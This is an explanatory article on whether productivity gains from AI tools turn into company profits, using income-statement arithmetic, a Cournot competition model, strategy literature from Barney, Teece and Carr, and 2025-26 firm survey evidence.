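# Do AI productivity gains become company profits?

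## How would an AI productivity gain become profit?

Much of the artificial intelligence (AI) that companies buy today consists of large language models, programs that read and produce text and computer code. Employees use them to draft documents, write software, answer customers and search files, and many businesses report that this work now goes faster, which is a productivity gain. Profit is the money left after a company has met all its costs, so the gain raises profit only if the company spends less or sells more as a result. The company keeps the extra profit only if the money does not go to higher wages, lower prices or bigger bills from suppliers.

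### Productivity and profit margins

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, defines productivity as the amount of goods and services produced relative to the amount of inputs used. Labour productivity counts only hours worked as an input, while total factor productivity counts labour, capital, energy, materials and bought-in services together. A company that replaces an hour of staff time with computing that costs the same therefore raises its labour productivity without lowering its production costs.

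Company accounts record money, and outsiders rarely see a firm's hours or physical output, so they often use revenue per employee to approximate labour productivity. This measure is rough because it also rises when a firm raises prices without producing more, or moves work to an outside contractor.

Profit can be measured in several ways, depending on which costs are deducted from revenue. *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compares the income statement to a flight of stairs, with sales at the top and a deduction at each step. In a sample statement from the SEC's *What is an income statement?*, a business has revenue of $835,000. Subtracting $250,000 in direct costs, such as raw materials and the labour that made the product, leaves a gross profit of $585,000. Subtracting another $210,000 in overheads leaves an operating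 profit of $375,000. After $7,000 of interest and $77,000 of income tax, net profit is $291,000. Dividing each profit figure by revenue gives a gross margin of 70%, an operating margin of 45% and a net profit margin of 35%. Changes in a margin are expressed in percentage points or in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

AI can change one of these margins without changing another. If a firm that sells telephone support needs fewer agents per call, its direct costs fall and its gross margin rises. If a manufacturer's finance department shrinks, the gross margin doesn't change, and the saving first appears in operating profit. Where the AI bill appears also depends on how the firm uses AI. A software company that builds a rented model into its product would normally count the usage fees as a direct cost, whereas AI subscriptions for office staff are an overhead.

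Operating profit is probably the most useful measure here because it excludes interest and tax, which AI does not directly affect. But companies calculate it in different ways. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the rules that companies in much of the world outside the United States follow. In a sample of 100 companies, IASB (2024) found that over 60 reported an operating profit, and that they calculated it in at least nine ways. The IASB's new standard requires a common definition for financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2027, so comparisons of operating margins across companies before then need some care.

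How much of a productivity gain becomes profit depends on how large the gain is and how firms and customers divide it. Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1994) argued in *The Three Faces of IT Value* that people who disagreed about the value of computers were often answering different questions: whether computers raise output, whether they raise the profits of the firms that buy them, or whether they benefit customers. Answering yes to one question does not settle the others. Profit can also rise without any gain in productivity, for example when a firm raises its prices or its energy bill falls.

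### Who has a claim on the gain

An adopter is a business that uses AI in its own work or products. Its workers may want a share of any productivity gain, as higher pay or shorter hours. Its customers may get a share through lower prices, particularly where rivals can buy the same tools and compete for the same orders.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes the chain of suppliers behind a company that adopts AI, and how each one charges. Model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train AI models and sell access to them, charging a subscription per user or a price per million tokens. A token is a small unit of text, roughly a word, used to measure usage. Several providers own no large data centres and rent computing from cloud platforms such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, commonly at an hourly price for each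 specialised chip. The platforms buy those chips, which manufacturers such as TSMC of Taiwan produce and of which Nvidia is the leading designer. An adopter may deal only with a model provider, or with a software company that has built someone else's model into its product, but part of what it pays goes to the suppliers further up the chain.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) points out that one company often holds several of these roles at once, as when a cloud platform also trains models and sells finished applications. The paper also notes that whoever controls scarce resources at the top of the chain, especially computing, can set prices for everyone further down.

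### From a saved hour to the income statement

The first step toward profit is saving time on a task. A task is only part of a job, so the percentage of time saved across the whole job is much smaller. If a tool halves the time a task takes, and the task fills a tenth of an employee's week, the tool frees 5% of the week.

The company then has to turn the freed time into money, because a salaried employee who finishes early costs the same as before. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists what a company can do with the gain: share it with staff through wages or reduced hours, use it to expand output and employment, or cut staffing and keep the surplus. If nobody decides how to use the freed time, it may disappear into the working day.

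Public bodies don't make profits, but they do have budgets, so they have had to decide when saved time counts as money. NHS England, which oversees the English health service, distinguishes two kinds of benefit in *Estimated impact of the £10 bn investment in NHS’s technology* (2026). A "cash releasing" benefit lowers costs or raises revenue, which frees money for something else. A benefit is non-cash releasing if, for example, an activity takes less time but staff numbers don't fall. One NHS England programme includes AI tools that listen to medical consultations and write the notes. NHS England estimates the programme's benefits at £15.3 billion, most of it staff time, and for now treats all of the productivity savings as non-cash releasing.

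The UK government's guidance on making the case for digital projects, *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), has a similar rule. Officials value saved hours at average salaries, but they may count the hours as job reductions only "in extreme cases", such as when a chatbot allows a department to close a call centre. The guidance splits the £6.3 billion a year that AI might save the Civil Service into £1.1 billion of cost reductions and £5.2 billion of productivity gains. A company that multiplies saved hours by salaries and calls the result "savings" has not necessarily saved any money.

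Part of the difficulty is that AI frees time in small pieces. *Ambient voice technology in health care* (Shand and Morris, 2026) gives the example of a clinician who saves two minutes per consultation. The clinician may end the day less tired, which is worth something, but two minutes is not enough for another appointment. Similarly, if forty people in an office each save an hour a week, the total is roughly one full-time post, but no single person's post has become unnecessary. The employer would have to rearrange the work before it could cut payroll.

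A company can turn an AI productivity gain into profit by cutting labour costs or raising revenue. To cut labour costs, it can reduce overtime, end agency contracts, leave vacancies open or dismiss people. To raise revenue, it can keep its staff and sell more, or sell something better at a higher price. Raising revenue depends on demand. A law firm that drafts contracts faster earns nothing extra unless more clients want contracts, and it may earn less if it bills by the hour. Extra sales also add costs for materials, delivery and support, so only part of the added revenue is profit. If the company charges more for the same volume, almost all of the added revenue is profit for as long as customers are willing to pay the higher price.

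The company has to subtract the cost of AI from either kind of gain. That cost includes the supplier's bill (which often rises with use), the work of fitting the tools into existing systems, and the work of checking their output. Checking is easy to miss because it is part of payroll, not a supplier's invoice. Shand and Morris mention that documentation time may rise at first because clinicians check the automatic notes for accuracy.

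Wages and prices respond last, often with a delay. Unit labour cost, the labour cost of one unit of output, links pay to productivity. The BLS explains that it rises when hourly pay grows faster than productivity and falls when productivity grows faster. If output per hour and hourly pay both rise by 4%, unit labour cost stays the same and workers have received the whole gain. For customers, the corresponding measure is pass-through, the share of a cost change that reaches them as a change in price. It tends to be high where competitors have had the same fall in costs.

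### A worked example

A hypothetical firm has revenue of 100, payroll of 40, other costs of 50 and an operating profit of 10. AI can speed up work that accounts for 12 of the payroll. It cuts the time for that work by a quarter, which frees staff time worth 3. The firm turns half of this into lower payroll, saving 1.5, and spends 1 on AI and on checking the results. Profit rises to 10.5. Competition then lowers the firm's prices by 0.5%.

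| Illustrative firm | Before AI | With AI, prices unchanged | With AI, prices down 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Payroll | 40 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| Other costs | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| AI and checking | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Operating profit | 10 | 10.5 | 10 |
| Operating margin | 10% | 10.5% | about 10.05% |

The 25% saving of time on the task adds at most half a percentage point to the company's margin. Most of the gain disappears before any rival reacts, because the task accounts for less than a third of payroll, half of the freed time neither cuts costs nor raises revenue, and two thirds of the money gained from the other half is spent on AI and checking.

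After the price cut, profit is the same as it was at the start, although the firm is more productive. It makes the same output with 3.75% less payroll, so if hours fell in line with pay, labour productivity rose by nearly 4% (less if the firm's own staff do the checking). Total factor productivity rose by only about 0.6%, because spending on AI and checking offset most of the saving in labour costs. Of the original 3, 1.5 remained with the staff as time the firm did not convert, 1 paid for AI and checking, and 0.5 went to customers, which left nothing for the owners.

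Profit here is a small difference between large sums, so a modest change in any of them is enough to remove the gain. With prices unchanged, a 1.3% pay rise for the remaining staff would remove it, as would an increase in the cost of AI and checking from 1 to 1.5. If the firm had converted only a third of the freed time into lower payroll, the savings would just have covered the cost of AI, and profit would have stayed at 10.

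The same firm could instead keep its payroll at 40 and use the freed time to sell 2% more at the old price, raising revenue to 102. If half of its other costs grow with sales, those costs would total 50.5. After spending 1 on AI and checking, the firm would again make a profit of 10.5. This route depends on finding customers for the extra output, whereas the cost route depends on management being willing and able to reduce staff costs.

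### When the gain lasts

Investors call earnings sustainable if they can expect those earnings to recur. A rise in profit from AI is sustainable only if it lasts after rivals copy the company's use of AI, suppliers raise their prices and any one-time savings end.

When competitors imitate a cost saving, the effect appears in a company's accounts as a price cut like the one in the example. Warren Buffett described this problem in a 1985 letter about the textile business of Berkshire Hathaway, the company he led. In the passage quoted in GuruFocus' *Warren Buffett's Early Letters*, he says that each proposal for cost-saving investment looked like an immediate winner. But every textile company was making the same calculation, and "viewed collectively, the decisions neutralized each other and were irrational." Imitation can also cancel extra sales. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026),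 each firm expects to win market share by automating ahead of its competitors, but when all of them automate equally, the gains in share cancel.

Repricing is a risk because most adopters rent AI from a supplier. A profit that depends on today's price per token or per user could shrink if the supplier charges more at the next renewal. A fall in AI prices would help the adopter, but it would help rivals just as much, so, as with imitation, the adopter would gain no advantage over them.

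One-off savings are harder to spot from outside. If a company uses freed time to clear a backlog of unbilled work, or puts off a year's hiring, its profit jumps and then falls back. A permanently smaller payroll lowers costs every year but adds to profit growth only once. The illustrative firm's profit grows by 5% in the year it rises from 10 to 10.5 and, if nothing else changes, does not grow the year after. Redundancy payments and set-up costs distort growth in the opposite direction, because they reduce profit in the first year and so make growth in the second look better than it is.

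## When does a firm keep the gain from a technology its rivals can buy?

The worked example above used an assumed price cut of 0.5%, which was enough for competition to remove the firm's extra profit. How far prices actually fall depends mostly on how many competitors have made the same cost saving and how easily customers can switch between firms.

### One firm's saving and an industry's saving

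In 1838, the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published a model we can use to work this out. In the model, several firms sell an identical product. Each chooses how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and the market price depends on total output. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and four firms each have a unit cost (the cost of making one more unit) of 60.

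Let P be the price, q one firm's output and c its unit cost, so its profit is (P − c) × q. Selling one more unit brings in P but lowers the price by 1 on the q units the firm already sells, so revenue rises by P − q. The firm stops expanding when P − q = c, which means q = P − c. Its total profit is therefore (P − c)².

Together, n firms produce nP − C units, where C is the sum of their unit costs. This total must also equal 100 − P, so P = (100 + C) / (n + 1). If four firms each have a unit cost of 60, C is 240 and the price is 68. Each firm sells 8 units and earns 64.

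Suppose a new tool cuts unit cost by 5 for any firm that uses it. If only one firm has the tool, C falls by 5 and the price falls by 1. That firm earns 144, and each rival earns 49. If all four firms have it, C falls by 20, the price falls by 4, and each firm earns 81. Customers receive 4 of the 5 saved on each unit, a pass-through of 80%. In general, pass-through is n / (n + 1) when every firm has the saving. When only one firm has it, the price falls by 1 / (n + 1) of that firm's saving.

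| Firms using the tool | Price | Profit of each user | Profit of each non-user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | – | 64 |
| 1 | 67 | 144 | 49 |
| 2 | 66 | 121 | 36 |
| 3 | 65 | 100 | 25 |
| 4 | 64 | 81 | – |

The first user's profit falls from 144 to 81 as its rivals adopt the technology, even though its own costs stay low. Before anyone used the technology, it earned 64 and its margin was 11.8% of revenue; its margin is now 14.1%. So a cost saving that all firms share can raise profit even when customers get most of the saving.

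That changes if the tool is expensive. Suppose it costs each user a fixed 20 a year. Before this fee, adopting the tool raises a firm's profit by between 56 and 80, depending on how many rivals already have it, so every firm should buy. But once all four have bought it, each earns 61 after the fee, which is less than before the tool existed. Buffett described this problem in textiles. Each firm's decision is sensible, because a firm that refused while the other three bought would earn only 25.

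How the total benefit is divided also depends on the number of competitors. With this kind of demand, n firms together keep 2 / (n + 2) of the benefit from a shared saving, and customers get the rest. A monopolist keeps two thirds, four firms keep a third and ten firms keep a sixth. As the number of firms grows without limit, the market approaches perfect competition, where the price equals unit cost, pass-through is 100% and a shared saving adds nothing to profit. A firm that alone has the saving would still earn 25 in that limit, because the price stays at its rivals' cost of 60 while its own cost is 55.

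Firms keep more of a saving when their products differ. If a rival's output lowers a firm's price only half as much as the firm's own output does, pass-through among four firms is about 71%. If rivals have no effect, each firm is a monopolist and pass-through is 50%. Even a monopolist cuts its price when its costs fall, because selling more becomes worthwhile. These percentages depend on the straight-line demand curve, and with other curves pass-through can be lower, or even above 100%. They also depend on firms choosing quantities. If firms with identical products set prices instead, two firms are enough to pass on a shared saving in full.

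So far the tool has reduced the cost of each unit. If it reduces overheads instead, for example by shrinking the finance department, the most profitable output doesn't change, so the price stays the same and the firm keeps the whole saving. New competitors can still erode that gain. Suppose each of the four original firms has overheads of 64 and just breaks even. If AI cuts those overheads to 44, each firm makes a profit of 20. But with five firms in the market, each would earn 44.4 before overheads, which is just enough to attract a fifth. Once that firm enters, each firm's profit falls to 0.4. An overhead saving should therefore last longest where entry is slow or requires a licence.

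### Why some advantages last

The model does not explain why rivals would fail to get the same saving. Hitt and Brynjolfsson start from the work of Michael Porter, a scholar of business strategy. If new firms can enter a market freely, they keep entering until profits only cover the cost of capital and pay the owners for anything unique they contribute. An input that every firm can buy therefore cannot produce higher profits than that, however productive it is. Higher profits require a barrier to entry, such as a patent, economies of scale or a distinctive product. Hitt and Brynjolfsson thought computers could raise or lower these barriers, because they help firms tailor what they sell but also help customers compare suppliers.

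The resource-based view of the firm looks for the barrier inside the company. Jay Barney set it out in a 1991 article, *Firm Resources and Sustained Competitive Advantage*. He assumed that firms in the same industry have different resources, and that some of these resources do not move easily from one firm to another. On those assumptions, a resource gives a lasting advantage if it meets four conditions:

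- It is valuable, meaning that it lets the firm lower its costs or serve customers better.
- It is rare among current and potential competitors.
- Competitors cannot easily imitate it, for instance because it grew out of the firm's particular history, because nobody knows exactly why it works, or because it depends on relationships between people.
- No other resource would do the same job.

Barney applied this test to computers. A machine that anyone can buy fails it, but an information system closely tied to how a firm's managers make decisions might pass. Richard Priem and John Butler objected in 2001 that the theory is close to circular, because it identifies valuable resources by the advantage they are supposed to explain. The conditions on imitation and substitution seem less open to this objection, since an observer can check whether rivals have copied a resource.

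Teece (1986), in *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, asked why innovators so often lose the profits from their inventions. He later revised his argument in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*. He starts from the observation that know-how earns nothing until a firm combines it with other assets, such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales service. If others can easily copy the know-how, owning it is worth little. Owning generic complementary assets, which any firm can buy or hire, adds little either. The profit then goes to whoever controls the specialised assets that the innovation needs and that are hard to obtain.

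Teece's main example is EMI, the British company that developed the CAT scanner. It introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973, lost its market lead within six years and left the business within eight. Teece also observes that patents protect new chemicals fairly well but new processes especially poorly. Most business use of AI changes a process.

Teece was writing about inventors, but a firm that rents AI is in a similar position to an inventor whose work anyone can copy, so his argument suggests that adopters with scarce assets would gain most. The Cournot model gives the same result. Suppose one of the four firms has a unit cost of 50, perhaps because of a better distribution network, while the others remain at 60. A shared saving of 5 per unit raises the stronger firm's profit from 256 to 289, a gain of 33, and each rival's from 36 to 49, a gain of 13. The stronger firm gains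 more because it sells more units, but its rivals gain more in percentage terms, so its relative lead narrows.

### Carr and his critics

The business writer Nicholas Carr went further and argued that the whole of information technology (IT) was ceasing to give firms an advantage. Carr (2003), in *IT Doesn’t Matter*, relied on three premises:

- A firm gains an edge only by having or doing something that its rivals can't.
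- Storing, processing and moving data are now available to everyone. The price of processing power fell from $480 per million instructions per second in 1978 to $4 in 1995.
- Ways of using IT spread too, because suppliers build the best practices into packaged software. A company that buys a generic application also buys a generic process.

Carr concluded that IT had become a cost of doing business, like electricity, and that most companies should spend less on it and let others go first. He accepted that early users could profit for a time. In 1976 American Hospital Supply, a distributor, launched a system that let hospitals order electronically, and for several years no competitor had one. From 1978 to 1983 the company's sales grew by 13% a year and its profits by 18%. But within a decade personal computers, packaged software and common networking standards had made the system a burden.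 Carr thought that a few companies, such as Wal-Mart and Dell, had used a temporary lead to build lasting advantages such as scale or a well-known brand.

*Harvard Business Review* published letters replying to Carr. Several writers agreed that basic computing had become a commodity, and they mostly attacked his third premise. John Seely Brown, a former chief scientist of Xerox, and the consultant John Hagel argued that not every company had the insight needed to use the technology, even though the technology itself was everywhere. In their account, Wal-Mart kept a productivity lead of about 40% because it had moved on to the next innovation by the time competitors copied the last one. They added that railways and electricity settled into standard designs fairly soon, whereas IT kept improving and creating new opportunities. Vijay Gurbaxani, a professor of information systems, wrote that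 management had always been the scarce resource. He cited research that companies spend five or ten times as much on the management practices that accompany a new technology as on the technology itself.

Carr replied that companies had always differed in how they organise work and use information, and that this did not make the technology the source of the difference. The two sides were closer than the title of his article suggests, since both thought that buying IT gives no lasting advantage by itself. They disagreed about how long a company that uses IT better can stay ahead of its imitators, and neither side had good data on that.

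The evidence on both sides was weak. Carr cited a comparison of 7,500 large US companies by the consulting firm Alinean, in which the 25 best performers spent 0.8% of revenue on IT, while 3.7% was typical. Alinean's founder, Tom Pisello, replied that the worst performers also spent well below average, so the comparison gives little support for spending less. On the other side, Paul Strassmann, a former chief information officer at Xerox and NASA, had found large differences in profit between firms with identical technology and similar IT budgets. This fits the view that management matters, but those firms could also have differed in their markets, brands or luck.

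### What happened to the gains from earlier technologies

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only a tiny share of the value they create. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) uses data on US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001 to estimate Schumpeterian profits, the extra profits that a firm earns because it has innovated. If innovators kept most of the value they created, profits would rise strongly when productivity grew fast, and prices would fall much less than costs. From the way these quantities moved together, Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first kept about 7% of the gain. He judged that this extra profit then shrank by around 20% a year, which left innovators with about 2.2% of the total value over the life of an innovation. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) added estimates for major industries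 and reached the same conclusion.

At that rate of decline, half of the extra profit is gone in about three years. However, the rate was Nordhaus's judgement, and the 2.2% is an economy-wide average that includes many ideas anyone could copy at once. His estimates are also for innovators. A firm that only buys a technology has less to protect, so it would probably keep no larger a share than innovators do on average, unless it owns a scarce asset of the kind Teece described.

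Hitt and Brynjolfsson's study is closer to the case of AI adopters because it covers firms that bought computers. They matched a survey of computer spending at 367 large US firms with the firms' accounts for 1988 to 1992, which gave 1,248 yearly observations. To measure productivity, they estimated how output varied with computers, other capital and labour. An extra dollar of computer capital was associated with about 87 cents of extra output a year, so computers would be worth buying even if each dollar of them cost 34 cents a year to own.

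They then tested whether firms with more computer capital earned more, comparing firms of similar size in the same sector and year. They found no link with return on assets or return on equity, which measure profit relative to what a firm owns and what its shareholders have invested. The link with shareholder returns was slightly negative, but when each year was tested separately, it was significant only in 1990. *Productivity without Profit?* (Hitt and Brynjolfsson, 1996) reported the same pattern for 370 firms, with higher productivity and more value for consumers but no unusually high profits.

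This is only weak evidence that profits stayed flat. Hitt and Brynjolfsson calculated that, if their productivity estimates were right, computers should have raised return on assets by about 0.7 percentage points. The profit test had a standard error of 0.95 points, so it would probably have missed a gain of that size. They also estimated that consumers gained $4.1 billion in 1990, based on firms' demand for computers as prices fell. That method measures a benefit to consumers only if competition forces firms to pass on their savings, so the estimate can't be used as evidence that firms did so.

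The period of measurement may also matter. In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) studied 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994. They found that computers contributed up to five times more to productivity when they measured changes over five to seven years instead of one. A study that relates this year's profit to this year's computers could therefore miss later gains, though the delay also gives rivals time to catch up.

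Later research did find an effect on profit. Sunil Mithas and three colleagues studied more than 400 companies worldwide from 1998 to 2003 and published their results in 2012. Their summary in MIT Sloan Management Review, *The Impact of IT Investments on Profits*, reports that IT spending was associated with higher profitability, more strongly than spending on advertising or research and development was. The gain came through sales, which were $12.22 higher per employee for each extra dollar of IT spending per employee, while the effect on operating costs was negligible.

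Only part of those sales would be profit. If a company kept 10 cents of each extra dollar of sales after its other costs, the $12.22 would yield $1.22, or 22 cents after paying for the IT. The causation could also run the other way, since companies whose sales are growing can afford more IT. Some of the added sales may have been taken from competitors, in which case the industry gained less than the individual firms did. Still, the pattern fits the theory, because rivals' price cuts erode a cost saving that everyone has, while a firm that uses IT to offer something distinctive has more protection. The effects varied more for IT than for advertising or research. The researchers thought this might be because only some companies had learned to manage IT well.

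*Data Driven Decisions* covers a management practice, basing decisions on data, rather than a technology purchase. Among 179 large US firms, those that followed this practice had output and productivity 5–6% higher than their other inputs and use of IT would explain. They were also more profitable and had higher market values. This supports Gurbaxani's view that good use of technology is scarcer than the technology itself. The correlation may have other causes, according to the paper, although the basic findings held up under several statistical checks.

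These studies suggest that the average profit gain from buying computers was small enough to be hard to detect, and that firms did better when they used computers to increase sales or changed how they made decisions. They do not show that firms always lose the gains from a common technology.

### How rented AI compares with earlier IT

Carr expected companies to buy more of their software as "Web services", paying a large supplier a fee much as they pay for electricity. Renting an AI model closely fits this description. American Hospital Supply had to develop its ordering system itself, and rivals without one were locked out for years. A firm that rents a model today has no such head start, because its competitors can usually rent the same one immediately, and they can all switch when the provider releases a better version. In this respect, rented AI fits Carr's second premise better than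 the IT of his own time did.

His third premise fits less well. Packaged accounting software carries out much the same process for every buyer, whereas what a language model does depends on the instructions and documents each firm gives it. Two insurers could rent the same model and use it quite differently, especially if only one has decades of well-organised claims records. In Teece's terms, the model is a generic asset and the records may be a specialised one.

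AI is still improving, which supports Brown and Hagel's argument that new openings keep appearing. But improvement can also destroy an advantage. If a company spends a year adapting a model to its work, and the next model does the same work without adaptation, competitors can catch up just by subscribing to the new model.

How suppliers charge also affects how much of the gain a firm keeps. Strassmann pointed out that an extra copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing, but when an AI provider charges by the token, the bill is part of the user's unit cost. A fall in token prices is then a saving that rivals share, as in the Cournot example, where four firms pass 80% of it on to customers. A flat subscription is more like an overhead and has less effect on the prices firms charge in the short run.

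Perhaps the most important difference is that AI can do some of the work that used to make established firms hard to copy. Teece noted that knowledge is hard to transfer when it is tacit, meaning people have it but have not written it down. If a newcomer can use AI to write software or draft contracts without hiring experienced staff, established firms lose some of that protection. Hitt and Brynjolfsson describe a similar effect in banking, where Thomas Steiner and Diogo Teixeira found that IT created enormous value but also let in new competitors with far lower prices. In the four-firm example, a single entrant would reverse the gain. With five firms at a unit cost of 55, the price is 62.5 and each firm earns about 56, compared with 64 before any of them had the tool.

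## How large are the productivity gains inside firms so far?

The examples so far have assumed how much AI saves, but company surveys suggest that the savings are small for most firms. In one large international survey, executives' answers imply that output per worker rose by an average of about 0.3% over three years, while studies of single tasks find gains of 14% or more. Both results can be right because a task is only part of a job and firms do not use all the time they save.

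### From one task to a whole firm

The estimated gain for a whole firm is the share of its work that AI affects, times the share of time AI saves on that work, times the share of the freed time that the firm puts to use. For the illustrative firm, the gain was 30% × 25% × 50%, or 3.75%.

AI often affects a smaller share of work than it seems, because many people who could use it for a task don't. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and found that within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Suppose drafting takes up 20% of a department's working time and 40% of the staff use AI for it. AI then affects 8% of the department's work. If it cuts those workers' drafting time by 40%, it frees 3.2% of the department's time, and if the department puts half of that time to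 productive use, the gain is 1.6%. Even if AI made drafting instant for everyone, it would free no more than 20% of the department's time.

A 40% time saving is realistic for some tasks. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang in which AI cut the time for writing tasks by 40%. It also cites a study in which AI raised the productivity of customer-support staff by 14%. Both studies tested tools from 2023 or earlier. Today's models can take on much longer tasks, so the savings may now be larger.

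Hours of use give another estimate. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 3,000 US employees surveyed in December 2025 used AI at work for an average of around 1.8 hours a week. If the assisted work took 40% less time than it would have without AI, those 1.8 hours replaced 3 hours of work, saving 1.2 hours, or 3% of a 40-hour week. If AI instead raised output per hour by 14%, it saved about a quarter of an hour, or 0.6% of the week. Assuming firms use half of the saved time, the gain is between 0.3% and 1.5%. The calculation may miss work that an AI agent does unattended, since employees may not count those hours as use.

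A bottleneck can reduce the gain in output to zero. Suppose five people in a legal department draft contracts, five others check them, and each person handles two contracts a week, so the department completes ten. If AI halves drafting time, the drafters can write twenty, but the checkers can still clear only ten. If the department could reassign staff so that a third drafted and two thirds checked, it would complete about 13 a week, a third more than before.

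Checking AI output seems to hold back many users. In a June 2026 European Central Bank survey, about 56% of workers who used AI said they completed more work. Those who saw no increase most often blamed the extra time they spent on review (EconoTimes, *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains*, 2026).

### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They used four existing business panels, three of which belong to central banks. The US and UK panels do not pay their members, and recruiters phone them first to confirm their position. This guards against impostors, who can fill paid online surveys of executives.

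Of these firms, 69% used some form of AI, from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. The most common use was generating text with language models, at 41% of firms. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all.

The Bank of England asked UK executives how AI had affected "the volume of sales per employee" over the past three years, and the other panels used similar questions. Executives chose one of five answers, from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. Most (89%) chose "no impact", and more than 90% reported no impact on employment. Yotzov and colleagues calculated an average by counting each small effect as 2.5% and each large one as 7.5%. They found a productivity gain of 0.29% over the three years, or about 0.1% a year.

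That average includes firms that do not use AI. If they all answered "no impact", the gain among users was about 0.4%, and roughly one user in six reported any effect. The average is also imprecise because the answer bands are wide. An executive who thinks AI has raised productivity by half a percent would probably choose "no impact". If every firm that gave this answer had really gained 0.5%, the true average would be about 0.7%.

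The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut jobs by 0.7%. US executives expect a productivity gain of 2.3%, while German and Australian executives expect 0.9%. Of all firms, 60% expect no effect. Executives in these panels have forecast their own firms' sales and employment fairly well a year ahead, but they have no comparable record of forecasting AI's effects. The average UK forecast rose from 1.5% to 1.9% in less than a year. US employees are less optimistic than executives and expect a gain of 0.9% at their firms, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study.

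*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 US financial executives in late 2025. The researchers asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue. By this measure, AI raised revenue per employee by about 0.6% in 2025, and the executives expected a rise of 1.8% in 2026. When asked directly about output per worker, the executives reported much larger gains for 2025, of about 1.7% in firms with fewer than 500 employees and 2.1% in bigger ones.

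Baslandze and colleagues think the gap mostly reflects delay. Staff may work faster but still spend time on experiments and training, and customers may not yet be paying for better quality. This would fit a J-curve, in which performance falls after a firm adopts a new technology and later rises above its starting level. As support, they note that the gains executives perceived in 2025 are close to the revenue-based gains those executives expect for 2026. But the 2026 figure is a forecast, so it shows only that the executives expect revenue to catch up.

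A less hopeful possibility is that executives are too optimistic about a tool they chose to buy. Firms may also not be using much of the time that staff save. The revenue-based gain is about a third of the perceived one, and in the worked example, a firm that converted only a third of its freed time into lower payroll just covered the cost of AI. The two fractions measure slightly different things, but the comparison suggests how a firm could notice faster work and see no extra profit.

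Revenue per employee also leaves out the cost of AI. The median firm with fewer than 500 employees expected AI to raise revenue per employee by 1.6% in 2026 and planned to spend $357 per employee on AI. For a firm with revenue of $200,000 per employee, a 1.6% gain would add $3,200 per employee. The firm would have to keep about 11% of that after its other costs to cover the $357.

Baslandze and colleagues compared firms by their reasons for investing in AI to find out where the gains come from. Firms that considered new or better products a very important reason had revenue-based productivity gains about 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025 than other firms that invested in AI. The difference was the same for firms that wanted to reach or serve customers better. Firms that wanted to cut labour costs had no clear advantage, though this motive mattered somewhat more among large firms.

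This resembles what Mithas and colleagues found for earlier IT, which raised profits more through higher sales than through lower costs. But the comparison covers only about 350 firms and shows a correlation with firms' motives, which may not match what they did. Revenue per employee also favours uses of AI that raise sales. If AI cuts a firm's energy or materials bill, profit rises but revenue per employee stays the same.

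Baslandze and colleagues found that growth in capital per worker accounted for only about 15% of the AI-related gain in output per worker. They used a standard formula in which growth in output per worker equals growth in capital per worker, multiplied by capital's share of income (usually about 0.3), plus a residual. Most firms rent AI, so they spend mainly on subscriptions, services and training, which do not count as capital. The residual may reflect greater efficiency, but also better quality, higher prices and changes in what the firm buys from suppliers.

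### Comparing adopters with other firms

Executives may misjudge what AI has done for their firms, so other researchers compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. Aldasoro and colleagues did this using a yearly European Investment Bank survey of about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States. They combined the answers from 2019 to 2024 with the firms' accounts. They counted a firm as an adopter if it used big data analytics and AI in at least part of its business.

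Larger and more innovative firms adopt AI more often, so a simple comparison of adopters with other firms is misleading. Adopters had about 16% higher revenue per employee than other firms of similar size and age in the same country, sector and year. After further adjustments for investment, profitability, debt and total assets, the difference was 2.8%.

To come closer to measuring the causal effect of AI, Aldasoro and colleagues replaced each European firm's use of AI with that of similar US firms. They matched each European firm with the five US firms in the same sector and size class that were most like it in investment per employee, innovation, use of bonds or shares for finance, and formal monitoring of performance. If most of the five used AI, they treated the European firm as an adopter. The US firms' choices should not depend on anything specific to the European firm, such as an unusually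 able manager.

On this measure, AI raised labour productivity by 4%. The estimate is imprecise, as the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 8%. Employment did not change detectably, and pay per employee was about 3% higher. Medium and large firms gained more than small ones.

Part of the 4% may be the effect of good management. The method assigns AI use to a firm partly because the firm innovates and monitors its performance. Both habits probably raise productivity by themselves, and the regression does not adjust for either. Most of the data also comes from before language models were common in business, when "AI" more often meant software for prediction or process automation.

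*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026. Firms that used AI more broadly performed better, but this may be because successful firms are more willing to try new tools. Among adopters, 57% used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. About two thirds of firms used it to assist people with their tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs.

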